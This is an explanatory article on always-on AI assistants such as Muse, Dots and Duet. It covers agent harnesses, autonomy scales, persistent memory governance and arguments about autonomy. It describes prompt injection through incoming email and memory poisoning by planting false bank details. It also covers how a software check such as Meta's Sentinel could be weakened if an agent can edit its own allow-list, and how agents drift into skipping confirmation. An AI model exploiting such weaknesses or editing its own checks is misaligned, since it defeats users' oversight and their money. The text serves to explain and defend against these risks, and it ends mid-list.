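# How much autonomy always-on AI assistants should have, and what platform safety limits can do

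## Always-on assistants and the platforms that run them

An always-on AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that keeps its memory, accounts and permissions from one request to the next and can start work without a new prompt. Several large technology companies released such assistants to the public in 2026. These assistants read mail, arrange appointments, fill in web forms and make purchases, and they keep working after the user closes the app. A chatbot stops once it has answered. In *AI in 2026*, Shivam writes that a chatbot can tell someone how to book a flight, whereas an agent can search for and compare flights, fill in the passenger's details and complete the booking once the passenger approves.

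### How an agent carries out a request

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money by itself. Developers turn it into an *agent* by adding a second program, the *harness*, which runs some of the model's output as commands and feeds the results back. The available commands are the agent's *tools*, such as searching a mailbox, adding a calendar entry, sending a payment or opening a web page. Most tools need *credentials*, which are passwords, keys or access tokens that prove to a bank or mail service that a request is authorized.

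Suppose the owner of a joinery workshop with nine employees has connected an assistant to the firm's mailbox, its shared calendar and a payment account. One morning she asks it to pay the timber invoice if it matches the order and to put the delivery in the calendar, and her request starts a loop.

1. The harness assembles one long text: the owner's message, the firm's written instructions, a description of each tool, and any notes from earlier work that seem relevant. It sends this text to the model.
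2. The model returns a command in a fixed format, here a search of the mailbox for the supplier's name.
3. The harness checks the format, attaches the mailbox credential, runs the search and adds the results to the text.
4. The model receives the longer text and returns further commands, which open the invoice and then the order confirmation. Both show €2,340.
5. The model returns a payment command. The harness can run it, refuse it, or hold it and show the owner an *approval prompt*, a request to allow this one action before it runs.
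6. Once the payment and the calendar entry have gone through, the model returns an ordinary sentence in place of a command. The harness passes it to the owner, and the loop ends.

Researchers describe such a run as a chain of states, actions and observations. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats that chain as the basic unit from which agents learn, just as chatbots learned from pairs of instructions and responses. It also attributes early agents' failures to commands in the wrong format, missing observations, failed tool calls and uncorrected errors partway through a run. At the joinery, the supplier may have written from a new address, so the search finds nothing and the model, with no invoice in its text, reports that there is nothing to pay.

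The model has no direct access to the bank. Its commands take effect only through the harness, so whoever controls the harness can stop a payment that the model has chosen to make. The model also retains nothing by itself from one pass to the next. Its output at step 5 mentions the invoice only because the harness put the invoice into its input. Everything else in the mailbox reaches the model the same way, so the supplier's words and the owner's words arrive in one text, and anyone who can email the firm can put sentences in front of the model. Security researchers call the hostile use of this *prompt injection*.

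### Who runs the harness

The *platform* is the company or software layer that runs the agent, holds its credentials and can block its actions. Meta is the platform for the assistant Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that the agent works on its own virtual machine (a software-defined computer) in the cloud, which also stores the user's data and credentials. It also says that Muse can use a password without seeing it. This can work if the harness in the loop above attaches the credential after the model has produced its command, because the password then never has to appear in the model's text.

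The model and the platform need not belong to the same company. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a self-hosted version of its service for running agents. According to Anthropic's *Articles* (2026), the customer hosts the agents, the credentials and the session history, and chooses where requests to Claude go. A business that uses this version becomes the platform, because its own machines run the commands that a Claude model produces. A private person can do much the same with a computer at home. An agent run this way is a *self-hosted agent*, and no company can intervene between a command and its effect.

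### What changes when the assistant stays on

Suppose the owner is pleased with the timber payment and tells the assistant to handle supplier invoices from now on. The assistant now keeps notes on suppliers and their terms, and it keeps its access to the payment account. It also needs something to trigger it, since she won't be typing a request each time.

An always-on assistant can start work on a schedule or in response to an event. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for July describe scheduled tasks that run with none of the user's devices online. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for September introduce automations that start when something changes in a connected app, such as new information arriving in a channel the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's always-on assistant, Claude Duet, can check a user's accounts every few hours and gets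 in touch only when something needs approval or attention. At the joinery, an invoice that arrives while the owner is asleep can set off the whole loop, from search to payment command.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines always-on systems by what they retain, "regardless of whether they literally run every second". What they retain matters more than whether they run all the time, though the term "always-on" and advertising that often uses "24/7" draw attention to their activity at night.

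Two programs at the joinery show why. One runs continuously. It checks the mailbox every minute, labels each message as an invoice, an order or something else, and keeps no record of it. A mistake produces one wrong label. The other runs for five minutes once a month and pays the regular suppliers using saved bank details. If a fraudster got false details into a message in March and the program saved them, it would pay the wrong account in April and again in May.

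Ding and colleagues describe the reasoning that fails here. If an agent resets after each task, a designer can check one episode at a time. An agent that received no malicious text and used only the tools it had permission to use has done nothing wrong. April's run passes that test because the prompt contains nothing suspicious and the owner authorized the payment tool. The fault lies in a note from March, so filtering April's mail won't find it.

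The note is one piece of the assistant's *persistent state*, which is everything that outlives a session and can shape later actions. Besides memory, Ding and colleagues include permissions, credentials, triggers and open commitments, and they examine each item for six properties, including who authorized it and where it came from. Their examples of failure are easy to adapt to a small firm. A login that the owner lent the assistant for one weekend's stocktaking still works in the autumn. A procedure that the assistant saved after one smooth purchase runs again with a supplier whose terms are different. The assistant relies on an old summary of payment terms over last week's email because the harness retrieves the summary more readily. Although nobody would call it a memory, a half-finished purchase still binds the firm when the deposit is paid and the balance is due in thirty days.

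An always-on assistant should still remember things, because persistence is most of what makes one worth having. It spares the user repetition and, according to Ding and colleagues, lets the agent adapt to a person without retraining the model. An owner who had to explain each supplier's terms every morning would save little effort by having an assistant pay her invoices. But she needs a way to correct what it remembers, and research on this is thin. The works that Ding and colleagues coded focus far more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it, repairing it or giving it up.

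Products differ in how much control users have over what an assistant remembers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, users of Dots, OpenAI's always-on assistants, can ask a dot not to use certain information, but they cannot delete individual memories and must delete the dot to clear what it has retained. An owner who discovered the false bank details would have to either tell the dot to ignore them or delete it and start again. Meta says that users can tell Muse to forget things. Anthropic lets users view, edit and delete everything remembered from Claude's ordinary chats and its Cowork tasks, though it does not offer this specifically for Duet.

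Continuous operation still matters because it removes the moment when a person might have noticed something odd. In the joinery's case, the March note causes the bad payment, which goes through in April because nobody is at the screen.

### The assistants of 2026

OpenClaw is the self-hosted assistant in the group, which users run on their own machines. Zhang and colleagues name an era of agents after it, characterized by lasting workspaces with files, logs, permissions and reusable procedures. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September to subscribers on some of its more expensive plans. By the end of the year, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* listed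 them as available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and two Business plans. Anthropic opened Claude Duet on 21 October as a research preview for its Pro and Max plans, with a waitlist for subscribers in the United States. Google's assistant is Gemini Spark, which The Indian Express lists among the rivals with the description "your 24/7 personal AI agent".

The joinery's owner is close to these companies' intended customer. The Indian Express describes Duet as being for professionals and small business owners, and able to connect to more than 6,000 outside apps. Access has also widened quickly. In September OpenAI released Dots to its Enterprise customers as a beta that was off by default, and within a few months it was on by default.

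Muse, Dots and Duet each work on a cloud computer that comes with the product, where the company can block an action. But the distinction between hosted and self-hosted assistants is not always clear. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that since November, users have been able to connect one dot to several of their own computers and choose which of them it uses for a task. A platform may then run the agent and hold some of its credentials while part of the work happens on the user's own computer.

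### Three places for a limit

Suppose the owner's most important rule is that no payment goes to a bank account the firm has not used before unless she approves it. This rule could go in three places.

A safeguard can be trained into the model. The developer trains the model on many situations until it tends to stop and ask when a supplier's bank details change. The model keeps this tendency in every harness, and the training can cover tricks that nobody thought to list. But because it is only a tendency, it will sometimes fail. It is also the same for every customer. The developer doesn't know which accounts a given joinery has paid before, and the joinery's owner cannot retrain the model to add that information.

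The owner's rule can sit in written instructions, as a sentence she adds to the text that the harness places before the model on every pass. Adding it takes her ten seconds, and she can fit it exactly to her firm. However, an email claiming that she has already approved the new account enters the same input as her rule, and the model's output depends on how it weighs the two. The rule can also lose detail over time. Harnesses condense long histories to save space, and Ding and colleagues warn that condensing can lose the precise identifier or date that a later action needs. If the owner gave her rule in conversation, by the end of the summer it may be only a vague note about being careful with large payments.

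A limit can also sit in software that the model cannot change. The harness, or the payment service behind it, checks the account number against a list and refuses the payment command if the number is not on it, however the command is worded. Meta describes a similar limit on Muse, saying that a separate agent called the Sentinel runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Meta unveils Muse, a personal AI agent to autonomously get things done*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, adds that the kernel, the core of the machine's operating system, enforces this. By the company's own account, then, the kernel guarantees that the Sentinel reviews every outgoing action, but the Sentinel could still approve or block the wrong ones.

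Unlike a trained tendency, a plain software check applies its rule exactly and without understanding the context. It can tell a new account number from an old one, but it will approve a padded invoice from a supplier the firm has paid for years. The check must also be one that the model cannot change, which needs verifying in each case. If the assistant can edit the file of approved accounts with its ordinary tools, the rule is hardly firmer than a written instruction. This is a particular worry on a self-hosted machine, where the agent may have all of its owner's rights.

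Companies can limit an assistant in several ways at once, and their announcements often don't specify which they mean. Meta says that Muse checks with the person before a purchase, and OpenAI says that the user reviews and approves every purchase a dot makes. Either safeguard could depend on training, an instruction or a lock in the payment software, and the three would fail in different ways and at different rates.

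People who study these systems disagree about three questions that the owner of the joinery faces. The first is how much the assistant should do without her, whether that means paying the suppliers it knows, answering customers, or only preparing drafts for her to send. The second is whether platform limits that she cannot switch off would make the assistant less useful or make it safe enough for her to trust with the payment account. The third is under what conditions the platform would miss a bad payment that it is supposed to catch.

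## Degrees of autonomy and permissions that last

The joinery's owner could limit her assistant to drafting emails for her to send, or she could let it pay invoices overnight and report the payments to her in the morning. An *autonomy level* describes how far an agent acts without its user by naming the role the user still has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a scale from 1 to 5 that other researchers have since adopted.

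### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues follow one request, for a research report on generative AI in the United States, through all five levels. The model, its tools and its environment stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*. She plans the work and does much of it herself, while the agent suggests search queries, completes lines of code or summarizes a page when she clicks a button. It takes only actions she has requested or approved. This suits work that requires expertise and where an error could have serious consequences or create legal liability.

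A *collaborator*, at level 2, shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it directly, and each takes some of the tasks. She might have the agent read reports and do the data analysis herself. She can rewrite whatever the agent produces, and take over its tasks if it starts citing papers that don't exist.

At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a *consultant*. It asks her which literature to read more deeply and whether its references look right. She can comment, pause it and have it redo a step, but she may not be able to edit its output or take control. If she wants to see the research questions before any data analysis starts, she has to tell the agent and let it change the plan.

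At level 4, the user is an *approver*, and the agent contacts her only when it cannot continue without her, such as when it hits a failure, needs a password or is about to take a consequential action. She can specify beforehand which actions need her approval. She sees the agent's plan, but the agent does not wait for her comments on it. When writing a report, a level 3 agent asks what sort of report she would like, whereas a level 4 agent chooses a bullet-pointed summary and asks her to confirm. Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for work with many small decisions, but they worry that a disengaged user will approve requests without much care.

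At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They would consider level 5 for an agent in a closed environment, where its mistakes cannot reach the outside world, or for work so complex that a person's corrections would make the result worse. In June 2025 their commercial examples went no higher than level 4, which included agents such as the programming assistant Devin. Both of their level 5 examples were research systems.

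### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its developer has designed it to work without the user. With the same model and tools, a developer can build an agent that stops before every action or one that runs to the end. A strong agent can therefore work at level 1, and a weak one can work at level 5 if its task is simple enough.

They also separate autonomy from *agency*, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day, doing sums that nobody checks. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has a lot of agency but little autonomy.

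For the joinery, this means a better model need not lead to fewer questions. If the assistant stops asking about payments after an update, someone chose that and could choose differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, define autonomy differently, as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. By that definition, a more capable model could count as more autonomous even if its developer makes it ask before every payment.

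The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring an agent's level of autonomy also depends on its capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise a person helps, at first only by giving approvals and then with more and more involvement, until the agent passes. The level depends on how much help the agent needed. The test does detect design, because an agent whose developer has told it to wait for approval would stall in the first round. But an agent that never consults anyone and does its work badly would also fail that round and be rated below level 5, even though its failure gives the user no more control over it. Autonomy and capability can be defined separately, but this test would not reliably distinguish them. This matters in practice because Feng and colleagues want outside bodies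 to certify the highest level at which an agent may run.

### An older scale in four parts

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels in a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment.

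Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined that idea by splitting a job into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function gets its own rating, from fully manual to fully automatic.

Suppose two assistants both ask the owner before they pay an invoice. One shows her the invoice next to the order so she can compare them. The other compares them itself, tells her the invoice is correct, and gives her a button to approve the payment. Feng and colleagues' scale puts both at level 4. On the older scale they differ, because the second assistant has automated the analysis and the owner is approving a conclusion she hasn't checked. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the degree of automation by its consequences for human performance, and those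 consequences differ here even though the owner presses a button in both cases.

The five levels are easier to use when comparing products because they give each product one number that refers to something a customer can recognize. They are also the scale researchers have applied to agents on the market.

### Thirty agents on the scale

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, rated 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Kevin Feng is also an author of the scale. The team worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The ratings therefore reflect what companies disclose, which may differ from what the products do.

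Most of the agents cover a range of levels. The 12 chat assistants generally fall between levels 1 and 3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. The five browser agents, which click and type on web pages for the user, operate at levels 4 and 5. Commercial products had therefore reached the top of the scale within six months of Feng and colleagues' examples. Perplexity's browser, Comet, carries on by itself once the user has sent a request. ChatGPT Agent, which Staufer and colleagues place between levels 2 and 4, stops for approval at sensitive steps such as a checkout.

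The remaining 13 are business platforms, on which a company builds agents for its own work. An employee sets up the agent at level 1 or 2, choosing its triggers and limits, often with suggestions from an AI system. Once running, the agent often operates at levels 3 to 5. Staufer and colleagues name six products whose agents start on an event, such as a new email or a change in a database, and finish the task with no human involved: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit. The list may be incomplete, because a separate case study by the same researchers describes HubSpot's Breeze agents, which are not on it, as running at level 5 when data changes or events trigger them. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but automatically triggered agents can work in the background without it.

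Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found none for four others that run autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. IBM watsonx and n8n are also among the six products whose agents start in response to an event, without a human. The companies may have stop controls they haven't described. If they don't, users have less control than they would even at Feng and colleagues' level 5, where they can at least switch the agent off. On some business platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to stop them all or withdraw the whole deployment.

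A product that operates at several levels of autonomy can confuse its users. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and takes actions on websites from the same chat window, so people may not anticipate when a request will have real consequences. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent.

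The index closed before Muse, Dots and Duet came out, so its nearest equivalents are event-triggered business agents. These agents show why an autonomy level alone is a poor description of an always-on assistant. The person setting up such an agent decides at that point what it may do, perhaps months before it acts.

### What a level leaves out

Suppose that in January the owner tells the assistant to pay any supplier's invoice that matches an order, and to ask her about the rest. This is a *standing permission*, which stays valid after the request for which she gave it. By Feng and colleagues' definitions, she is now an approver, at level 4. When a matching invoice arrives in April, the assistant pays it without asking her. For that payment she is at most an observer, and she may be asleep when it happens. The assistant's level is the same as in January, even though the supplier's bank details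 and the firm's cash position may have changed.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of the field, argue that a single scale of autonomy hides the variables that matter most for usefulness and risk. They propose three dimensions. *Delegated authority* is what the system may change and who has to authorize it. *Temporal persistence* is whether goals, memory, credentials and obligations survive from one task to the next. *Environmental coupling* is how directly the system's actions affect the world, ranging from a resettable test copy to a live bank account. These can vary independently of one another and of the model's ability, so even a weak model can hold broad credentials.

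The survey by Ding and colleagues defines always-on systems by what they retain, and its test for persistence has three parts. The agent must have an identity that survives a restart, so that someone can hold it to account for what it did before. It must keep lasting information of its own that it can change. And it must be able to use that information in later actions, because a note that is never read has no effect. The joinery's monthly payment program passes all three parts, although it runs for only five minutes at a time.

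Ding and colleagues add an obligation that applies when the retained information can affect anything important, which they call *temporal accountability*. The system should show what information it had, when it had it and why it acted. It should also let people find and correct information that turns out to be false. They say current systems often fail to do this.

### Six properties of a stored item

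To check whether a system meets that obligation, Ding and colleagues ask six questions about each item it stores. The table applies them to the false account number that a fraudster got into the joinery's records in March.

| Property | Question | The account number saved in March |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits this item to influence an action? | Nobody approved the number. January's permission to pay covers whatever number is in the notes. |
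| Scope | For which users, tasks, tools and periods may the assistant use it? | Payments to one timber supplier, with no end date |
| Mutability | Can someone revise it, replace it, let it expire or lock it? | The assistant replaces it whenever a newer message gives a different number. |
| Provenance | Which source, date and later changes produced it? | An email from an address that the firm had never seen before |
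| Recoverability | Can the firm undo what the item has caused? | The owner can correct the note. She may not get April's payment back. |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | It looks like a plain fact, but it decides where money goes. |

Ding and colleagues write such an item as a record with eight fields:

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

*v* is the content, in this case the account number. The next six fields hold its authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability and actionability, and τ is a time stamp. Most memory systems represent only *v* explicitly. A system that saved only the account number cannot later determine that it came from a stranger's email.

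The six properties depend on one another. Provenance is often the evidence for authority, since an instruction from the owner counts for more than one from a supplier. Actionability determines how strict the other checks need to be. A payment procedure needs stricter checks than a note about a customer's favorite wood, because a mistake in the procedure sends money out wrongly each time it runs, while a mistake in the note leads to a poor suggestion.

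### Five rules for state that lasts

An *invariant* is a condition that must hold no matter how often a system's contents change. Ding and colleagues propose five invariants for agents that keep state. An agent that forgets everything after each task automatically meets all five, because it keeps nothing that it could later misuse.

*Authority monotonicity* means that a stored item may influence an action only under a permission that is still in force. A permission may narrow over time but must never quietly widen again. If in July the owner withdraws permission to make payments, the assistant must not pay an invoice in August just because it queued the payment in June.

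*Scope non-expansion* means that an item must not spread to new uses unless someone decides it should. If the assistant has one note that lets it pay timber invoices and another that lets it pay the lease on the van, it must not merge them into a general permission to pay the firm's bills when it condenses its notes. Scope can also expand through habit. Ding and colleagues describe how a preference for fast checkout can build up over many exchanges until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirmation.

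Condensing also requires *provenance preservation*, which means keeping enough of each item's history for someone to check it later. "The timber supplier has a new account number" is of little use to an owner investigating a fraud if the summary has dropped the email that the number came from.

Once she finds and deletes the false number, *deletion propagation* requires the deletion to reach every copy, including the monthly summary and any saved payment template. *Rollback traceability* requires each action to keep a link to the items that justified it. The owner could then ask which payments relied on the March note and get a list of the April and May payments, without searching a year of bank statements.

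Provenance and deletion can conflict, because a log that nobody can alter is good evidence of where an item came from but is also a copy that cannot be deleted. Ding and colleagues found no work that had resolved this conflict.

### Where the research is thin

Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the operations and properties each covers. Of these, 269 cover retrieving stored information and 200 cover writing it. Auditing how an agent used its information appears in 88, forgetting in 66, and rollback, which means undoing the decisions that a bad item caused, in 27. Among the six properties, mutability is the most common, with 160 works, and authority the least common, with 72. No work reports how often recovery succeeds after information has been corrupted, or what resources it requires.

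Ding and colleagues aimed most of their searches at the topics that turned out to be scarce, such as permissions, deletion and rollback, so the scarcity is unlikely to come from looking in the wrong places. Those searches raised the share of works on governing state from about a sixth to about a third, and further searching added little. A second person recoded 236 of the works without seeing the original labels and agreed fairly well, at 0.82 for the operations and 0.74 for the properties. Ding and colleagues still call their counts scoping estimates rather than a census of the field. Work on governing state is growing, but it was still a minority of the works from 2026.

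The figure of 27 probably makes the kind of repair that matters most to the joinery look more common than it is, because it combines three kinds: restoring a stored fact, undoing a half-finished task and reversing an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues say that the last kind, which includes getting a payment back, is even rarer.

Ding and colleagues also consider an objection to their own conclusion. Researchers may have neglected rollback because most of what agents store is disposable, and a wrong preference can simply be overwritten. They may have neglected authority because many agents serve one trusted user, so detailed permissions would add work without reducing risk. Ding and colleagues accept this where the stored information is short-lived, and limit their claim to information that a system keeps and that has consequences. The objection is reasonable for an assistant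 that remembers how the owner likes her emails to sound, but weak for one with her payment account, because the fraudster's email reached the notes even though she was the only user.

### Lasting memory and lasting authority

Zhu and Cai divide persistence into six kinds. A system can retain a conversation, a task that it can pause and resume, memories of past events, or learned skills. Its environment can stay changed, or keep changing, while the agent isn't observing it. The system can also retain *authority*, meaning credentials or permission to act after the original exchange ends. They stress that none of the other five gives an agent legitimate authority to keep acting, and that lasting permissions carry a different kind of risk from lasting memory.

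An assistant that remembered the false account number but had no access to payments could do only limited damage. It might put the number in a draft, but the owner would have a chance to notice. An assistant with payment access but no memory would read each invoice afresh and might pay whatever account was printed on it. The joinery's assistant has both memory and payment access, and the loss in April would not have happened without both the note from March and the permission from January.

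The owner also has to remove the assistant's notes and its permissions separately. If she deletes the notes, the assistant can still use the payment account. If she withdraws that access instead, the false number stays in the notes and does harm again when she restores access. A "forget this" button clears only the memory, but an owner who relies on it may believe she has also withdrawn a permission.

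Zhu and Cai say that an agent that repeatedly changes live systems needs explicit conditions for renewing its permission and a way for someone to revoke it. They also call for budget limits, checkpoints and audit records. While the permission stands, policies may change, assumptions may stop being true, and the agent's actions may start to affect people nobody considered at the start. The public evidence Zhu and Cai reviewed is much stronger on whether agents complete a bounded task than on whether they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

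Ding and colleagues describe a proposal by Zhu and Wang that avoids lasting authority by turning the user's stated intent into a policy for a single session. The policy can only reduce what the agent's credentials allow. This would work well for a single invoice that the owner asks about in person. It fits an always-on assistant less easily, because an invoice that arrives at night comes without a new instruction from her. If she wants the assistant to pay while she sleeps, some permission has to remain in force after her last message, and she has to decide how long it lasts and what it covers.

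### Six actions at the joinery

The table lists six things the owner might let the assistant do. The levels follow Feng and colleagues' definitions, and the other columns show what those levels leave out.

| Action | Level | Duration of the permission | Scope | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to a customer when the owner asks for one | 1, operator | One request | One email thread | Complete, since she can delete the draft |
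| Plan the week's deliveries with her in the shared calendar | 2, collaborator | Until they finish the plan | One week of the calendar | Easy, since she can move the entries back |
| Work out the price of a staircase, asking her about the wood and the profit margin | 3, consultant | Until the quote is ready | The price list and one customer's file | Easy until she sends the quote, hard if the customer accepts it |
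| Pay a new supplier after she approves the payment | 4, approver | One payment | One account and one amount | Poor, since the money may not come back |
| Pay regular suppliers when the invoice matches an order, and ask her otherwise | 4, approver | Until she withdraws it | All regular suppliers, at any hour | Poor, and an error can repeat with each invoice |
| Label incoming mail overnight | 5, observer | Until she withdraws it | Labels in the firm's mailbox | Easy, since she can change a label |

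The assistant has the most autonomy when it labels mail, which is one of the safest tasks in the table. A wrong label might delay a reply by a day. The assistant has less autonomy over both kinds of payment, and a mistake in either could cost the firm thousands of euros.

The two payments are at the same level and equally hard to reverse, but they expose the firm to different risks. The owner approves a payment to a new supplier with the invoice in front of her, and her approval covers only that transfer. She approved payments to the regular suppliers once, in January, and that approval covers every matching invoice that arrives afterwards. Anyone who learns what a matching invoice looks like can exploit that standing approval.

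She could make the standing permission safer while keeping the assistant at level 4. The permission could expire every three months unless she renewed it, apply only to invoices under €3,000, and exclude any supplier whose account number had changed since the last payment. The assistant would still pay most invoices while she slept, but in April it would have asked her about the false number from March. She would have to renew the permission four times a year, and an occasional payment would be late.

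## Arguments for wider and narrower independence

The joinery owner's payment permission, capped at €3,000 and renewable every three months, is a compromise. A cautious adviser would ask why a program should move her money at all while she sleeps, and a bolder one would ask why she should keep renewing permission to pay suppliers she has paid for years. Both have serious arguments, and the strength of each side's arguments depends largely on a few numbers.

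### The case against full autonomy

Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that developers should not build fully autonomous AI agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output and nothing else depends on it. At higher levels, the model picks between branches that a developer wrote, chooses the inputs for a tool, or decides whether the program takes another step. At the highest level, the only one the paper counts as fully autonomous, the model writes and runs new code beyond any constraints that people set beforehand.

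1. Each step up the scale moves control from people to the system.
2. The more control people give up, the greater the risks to them.
3. Full autonomy brings no clear benefit that would make up for those risks.
4. Developers should therefore build agents that leave people some control, and should not build fully autonomous ones.

Mitchell and colleagues built this scale so that control shifts along it. But it ranks systems by who writes the code, and harm depends at least as much on what the code can reach. The joinery's monthly payment program writes no code, so it sits below the top of the scale, yet it could empty the firm's account. An agent that writes and runs code on a sealed test machine can't do much damage. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that the sealed machine is a constraint, so this agent isn't fully autonomous. That answer would keep their definition consistent, but it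 would also mean that the constraints matter more than who writes the code.

The paper argues that risk grows as people give up control. It examines 14 values, using product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. For privacy, safety and security, it finds that more autonomy only adds risk. For example, an agent that can shop from someone's bank account could also drain it. For efficiency and the help users get, it finds that both benefits and risks grow. The argument relies on examples, not measured rates of harm, and it holds only when other things are equal. An agent that pays bills without asking from an account with €500 may put less at risk than one that asks before each payment from an account with €50,000.

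Their most striking example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. An officer who had seen only the faulty display would have had no more information than the computer. The case supports independent checks at least as strongly as it supports keeping a person in charge.

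The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit seems to conflict with Mitchell and colleagues' own list, in which help and efficiency can grow with autonomy. It makes more sense if it covers only the last step, from partial to full autonomy. They consider the hope that artificial general intelligence, a system as broadly capable as a person, could help with problems such as hunger and climate change, and answer that people should keep some control even over that. It is hard to name a task at the joinery that needs an agent nobody can limit. The conclusion is therefore sound for the agents it covers, but it doesn't settle the owner's question. Every arrangement she is considering, including overnight payments, leaves her some control, so the conclusion doesn't rule any of them out.

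### The privacy objection

In *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust*, the campaign group Privacy International objects to the access that assistants need, whatever they do with it. Its argument has four premises.

1. An assistant needs constant access to a person's apps, data and devices, and becomes more useful the more of them it can use.
2. Joining these sources produces a record that reveals more than the sources do separately.
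3. Companies that sell automation want as little friction as possible, and the friction consists of the user's knowledge and consent.
4. A program with access to everything is a valuable target, and attackers can reach it through any app that it reads.

Privacy International concludes that until developers make a strong case for the safety of their assistants, it may be too early to trust them.

Nobody in the industry disputes that agents need data. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* calls an agent without access to a calendar or credit card little more than a glorified chatbot. Whether agents need constant access is more open to question. To pay an invoice, the joinery's assistant needs access to the supplier's emails, the order and the payment account for a few minutes, but not to the owner's photographs or location. Privacy International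 itself asks for minimal, momentary access, so a platform could meet part of its demand without giving up the product.

Privacy International imagines an assistant that combines a playlist called "depressing songs" with recent text messages to infer how the listener feels and why. But an assistant has to join two sources even to match an invoice to an order, so it makes more sense to ask where the result can go. According to Observer's *Meta's Muse Wants to Become the Interface for Your Digital Life* (2026), Meta says that it does not share Muse data with its advertising systems and that users can keep their conversations out of model training. These are the company's own assurances, and Privacy International wants users and outsiders to verify such claims through regular audits.

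Its evidence on friction is Microsoft's Recall, a tool that took a snapshot of the user's screen every few seconds. After Microsoft launched it in May 2024, critics found that it stored a searchable record of almost everything on the screen. Public pressure led Microsoft to make the tool opt-in and encrypt the database, which restored some friction, but only after launch. In April 2025 the security analyst Kevin Beaumont confirmed those improvements, but found that the filter for sensitive data did not seem to work reliably and that a PIN was enough to open the snapshots.

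Asking people for permission also protects them less than one might hope. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* (2025) reports a study in which a simulated assistant asked participants for pieces of their data. About 90 percent shared information that the task didn't require in at least some scenarios. Participants also withheld their Social Security numbers almost half the time, even when the task required them. Asking more often would not by itself correct either mistake.

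Safeguards such as Muse's virtual machine and approval prompts limit what a hijacked assistant can do, but they don't stop it from reading. Unlike Mitchell and colleagues' argument, the privacy objection hardly depends on the level of autonomy. An assistant that only drafts replies may have read the whole mailbox. If the owner stops letting it make payments overnight and goes back to having it write drafts, she protects her money, but her customers' letters are as exposed as before.

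### Duties to users and to everyone else

Gabriel and Manzini (2024), in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, summarize a Google DeepMind report that also considers how assistants affect people who never chose to use one. They warn that with more autonomy, an assistant is more likely to cause an accident through an unclear or misread instruction, or to act against its user's values. A person who comes to depend on an assistant, emotionally or materially, may also lose some of her ability to run her own life. Gabriel and Manzini conclude that society must set limits on the technology, and that the values built into assistants must fit wider social standards as well as the user's wishes.

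The risk that an assistant will misread instructions is as much a reason to write clear instructions as to limit its autonomy. A standing rule that the owner wrote carefully may leave less room for error than a request she types in a hurry from a building site.

Requiring the user's approval does less to address effects on other people. Gabriel and Manzini describe thousands of assistants that all try to book the same service at once and might crash it. This could happen even if every user had approved her own booking. Each user controls only her own assistant, so any remedy has to come from the platforms or the booking service.

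An assistant can reduce its owner's independence by having too much autonomy or too little. An owner who stops reading invoices may get worse at spotting inflated ones, while an owner who spends her evenings approving calendar entries has little control over her own time. Their summary doesn't specify a level of autonomy that would meet these duties, and probably no single level could.

### The case for work that nobody watches

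The argument for wider independence begins with the shortage of human attention.

1. Much of an always-on assistant's value lies in work that it does while the user is elsewhere.
2. Every question takes some of the attention that the assistant was supposed to save.
3. Models can already handle more autonomy than people give them.
4. The accounts and the money belong to the user, so the user has the right to decide what risks to run.
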